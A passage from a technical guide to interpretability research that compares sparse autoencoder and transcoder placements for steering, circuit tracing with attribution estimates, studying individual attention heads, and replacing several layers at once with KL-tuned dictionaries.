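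A proper comparison would steer the same behaviours from every layer. It would tune $\alpha$ separately for each layer, because residual vectors get longer with depth and a steering vector of fixed length becomes relatively weaker. Its score would also need to include accuracy. When McGrath and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B to describe the Andromeda Galaxy like a pirate, most facts were still correct at a strength of 0.6. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the language model grading the answers still gave a high score. With such a grader, the layer that tolerates the strongest steering could score best even if its answers are inaccurate.

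### Tracing a circuit

A circuit can pass through any layer, so a researcher looking for one can't choose a single layer in advance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues (2024), the standard example of circuit analysis with SAEs, uses dictionaries for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues say the purpose of Gemma Scope is essentially to scale this work up to larger models.

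The method compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". It also needs a measure of the model's behaviour, $m$, such as the score for "have" minus the score for "has". If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ on the first prompt and $f_i'$ on the second, the effect of swapping in the second value is approximately

$$(f_i' - f_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

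If a latent for plural subjects goes from 0 to 3 and the derivative is 0.4, its estimated effect is 1.2 in favour of "have". One backward pass gives the derivatives for every latent at every site, so searching a whole set of dictionaries is practical. The latents with large effects become nodes of the circuit, as do the reconstruction errors, so the graph shows how much the dictionaries missed. The estimate assumes a linear response, so large effects need to be checked by changing the activation.

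The sublayer dictionaries help show whether a layer's attention heads brought the information about the plural from another token or its MLP computed it. With residual dictionaries alone, one would have to infer this by comparing neighbouring layers, whose latents often don't match.

Transcoders are a reasonable replacement for the MLP-output SAEs for finding links that hold across inputs. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs but may skip steps. There is little direct evidence on how much each extra site improves a circuit. A researcher could test this by tracing the same behaviour with one site and then with three, and checking which graph better predicts the effect of interventions on the original model.

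On a small budget, narrow dictionaries at every layer are better than wide ones at a few layers. When a dictionary lacks a latent, an error node shows that something is missing, but when a layer has no dictionary, every step inside that layer is hidden. Choosing a smaller model that already has a full suite of dictionaries may be better still.

### Studying one head

One dictionary trained on $z$ in a head's layer is often enough to study what that head writes. In GPT-2 Small, this dictionary has 38 million parameters, about 3% of the full three-site set. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 include suitable dictionaries for every layer, but Llama Scope doesn't, because its attention dictionaries are trained on the attention output.

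Explaining why the head attends to certain tokens requires a second dictionary, trained on the residual stream entering the layer, to decompose the queries and keys. This doubles the total to about 76 million parameters. If the head relies on earlier heads, as some induction heads do, the study becomes a small circuit analysis and also needs dictionaries at the earlier heads' layers.

Anyone who trains a new attention dictionary should check for dead latents. Active subspace initialisation helps prevent them and takes little extra compute. A good way to check the finished dictionary is to test its explanation of a head with an experiment that doesn't use the dictionary, as Kissane and colleagues did with random repeated tokens.

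### Replacing several layers at once

Some projects need the model to keep working when reconstructions replace its activations at several layers at once. Delta loss measured at one site at a time is a poor guide for these projects, because it doesn't measure how errors at different layers combine.

Poduval and colleagues' results favour ReSAEs for a few selected layers of the residual stream, if each dictionary can have at least 160 active latents. Researchers who want to replace every MLP can use either a transcoder for each layer or a cross-layer transcoder, which is much larger in deep models.

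A further option is to train dictionaries for their effect on the model's output. McDougall and colleagues did this in a short final stage for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, by minimising

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

Here MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The factor $\alpha$ rescales KL to the same size as MSE at each step, so $\beta$ alone sets the balance between them. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training, and with $\beta = 1$ the two terms count equally. The method targets the errors the model is sensitive to, which should matter most on the residual stream, where equal relative errors do the most damage. But a dictionary tuned alone still receives clean activations, so it may work less well when its input contains errors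 from other dictionaries. One should therefore insert all the dictionaries in sequence and measure the loss again before relying on them together.
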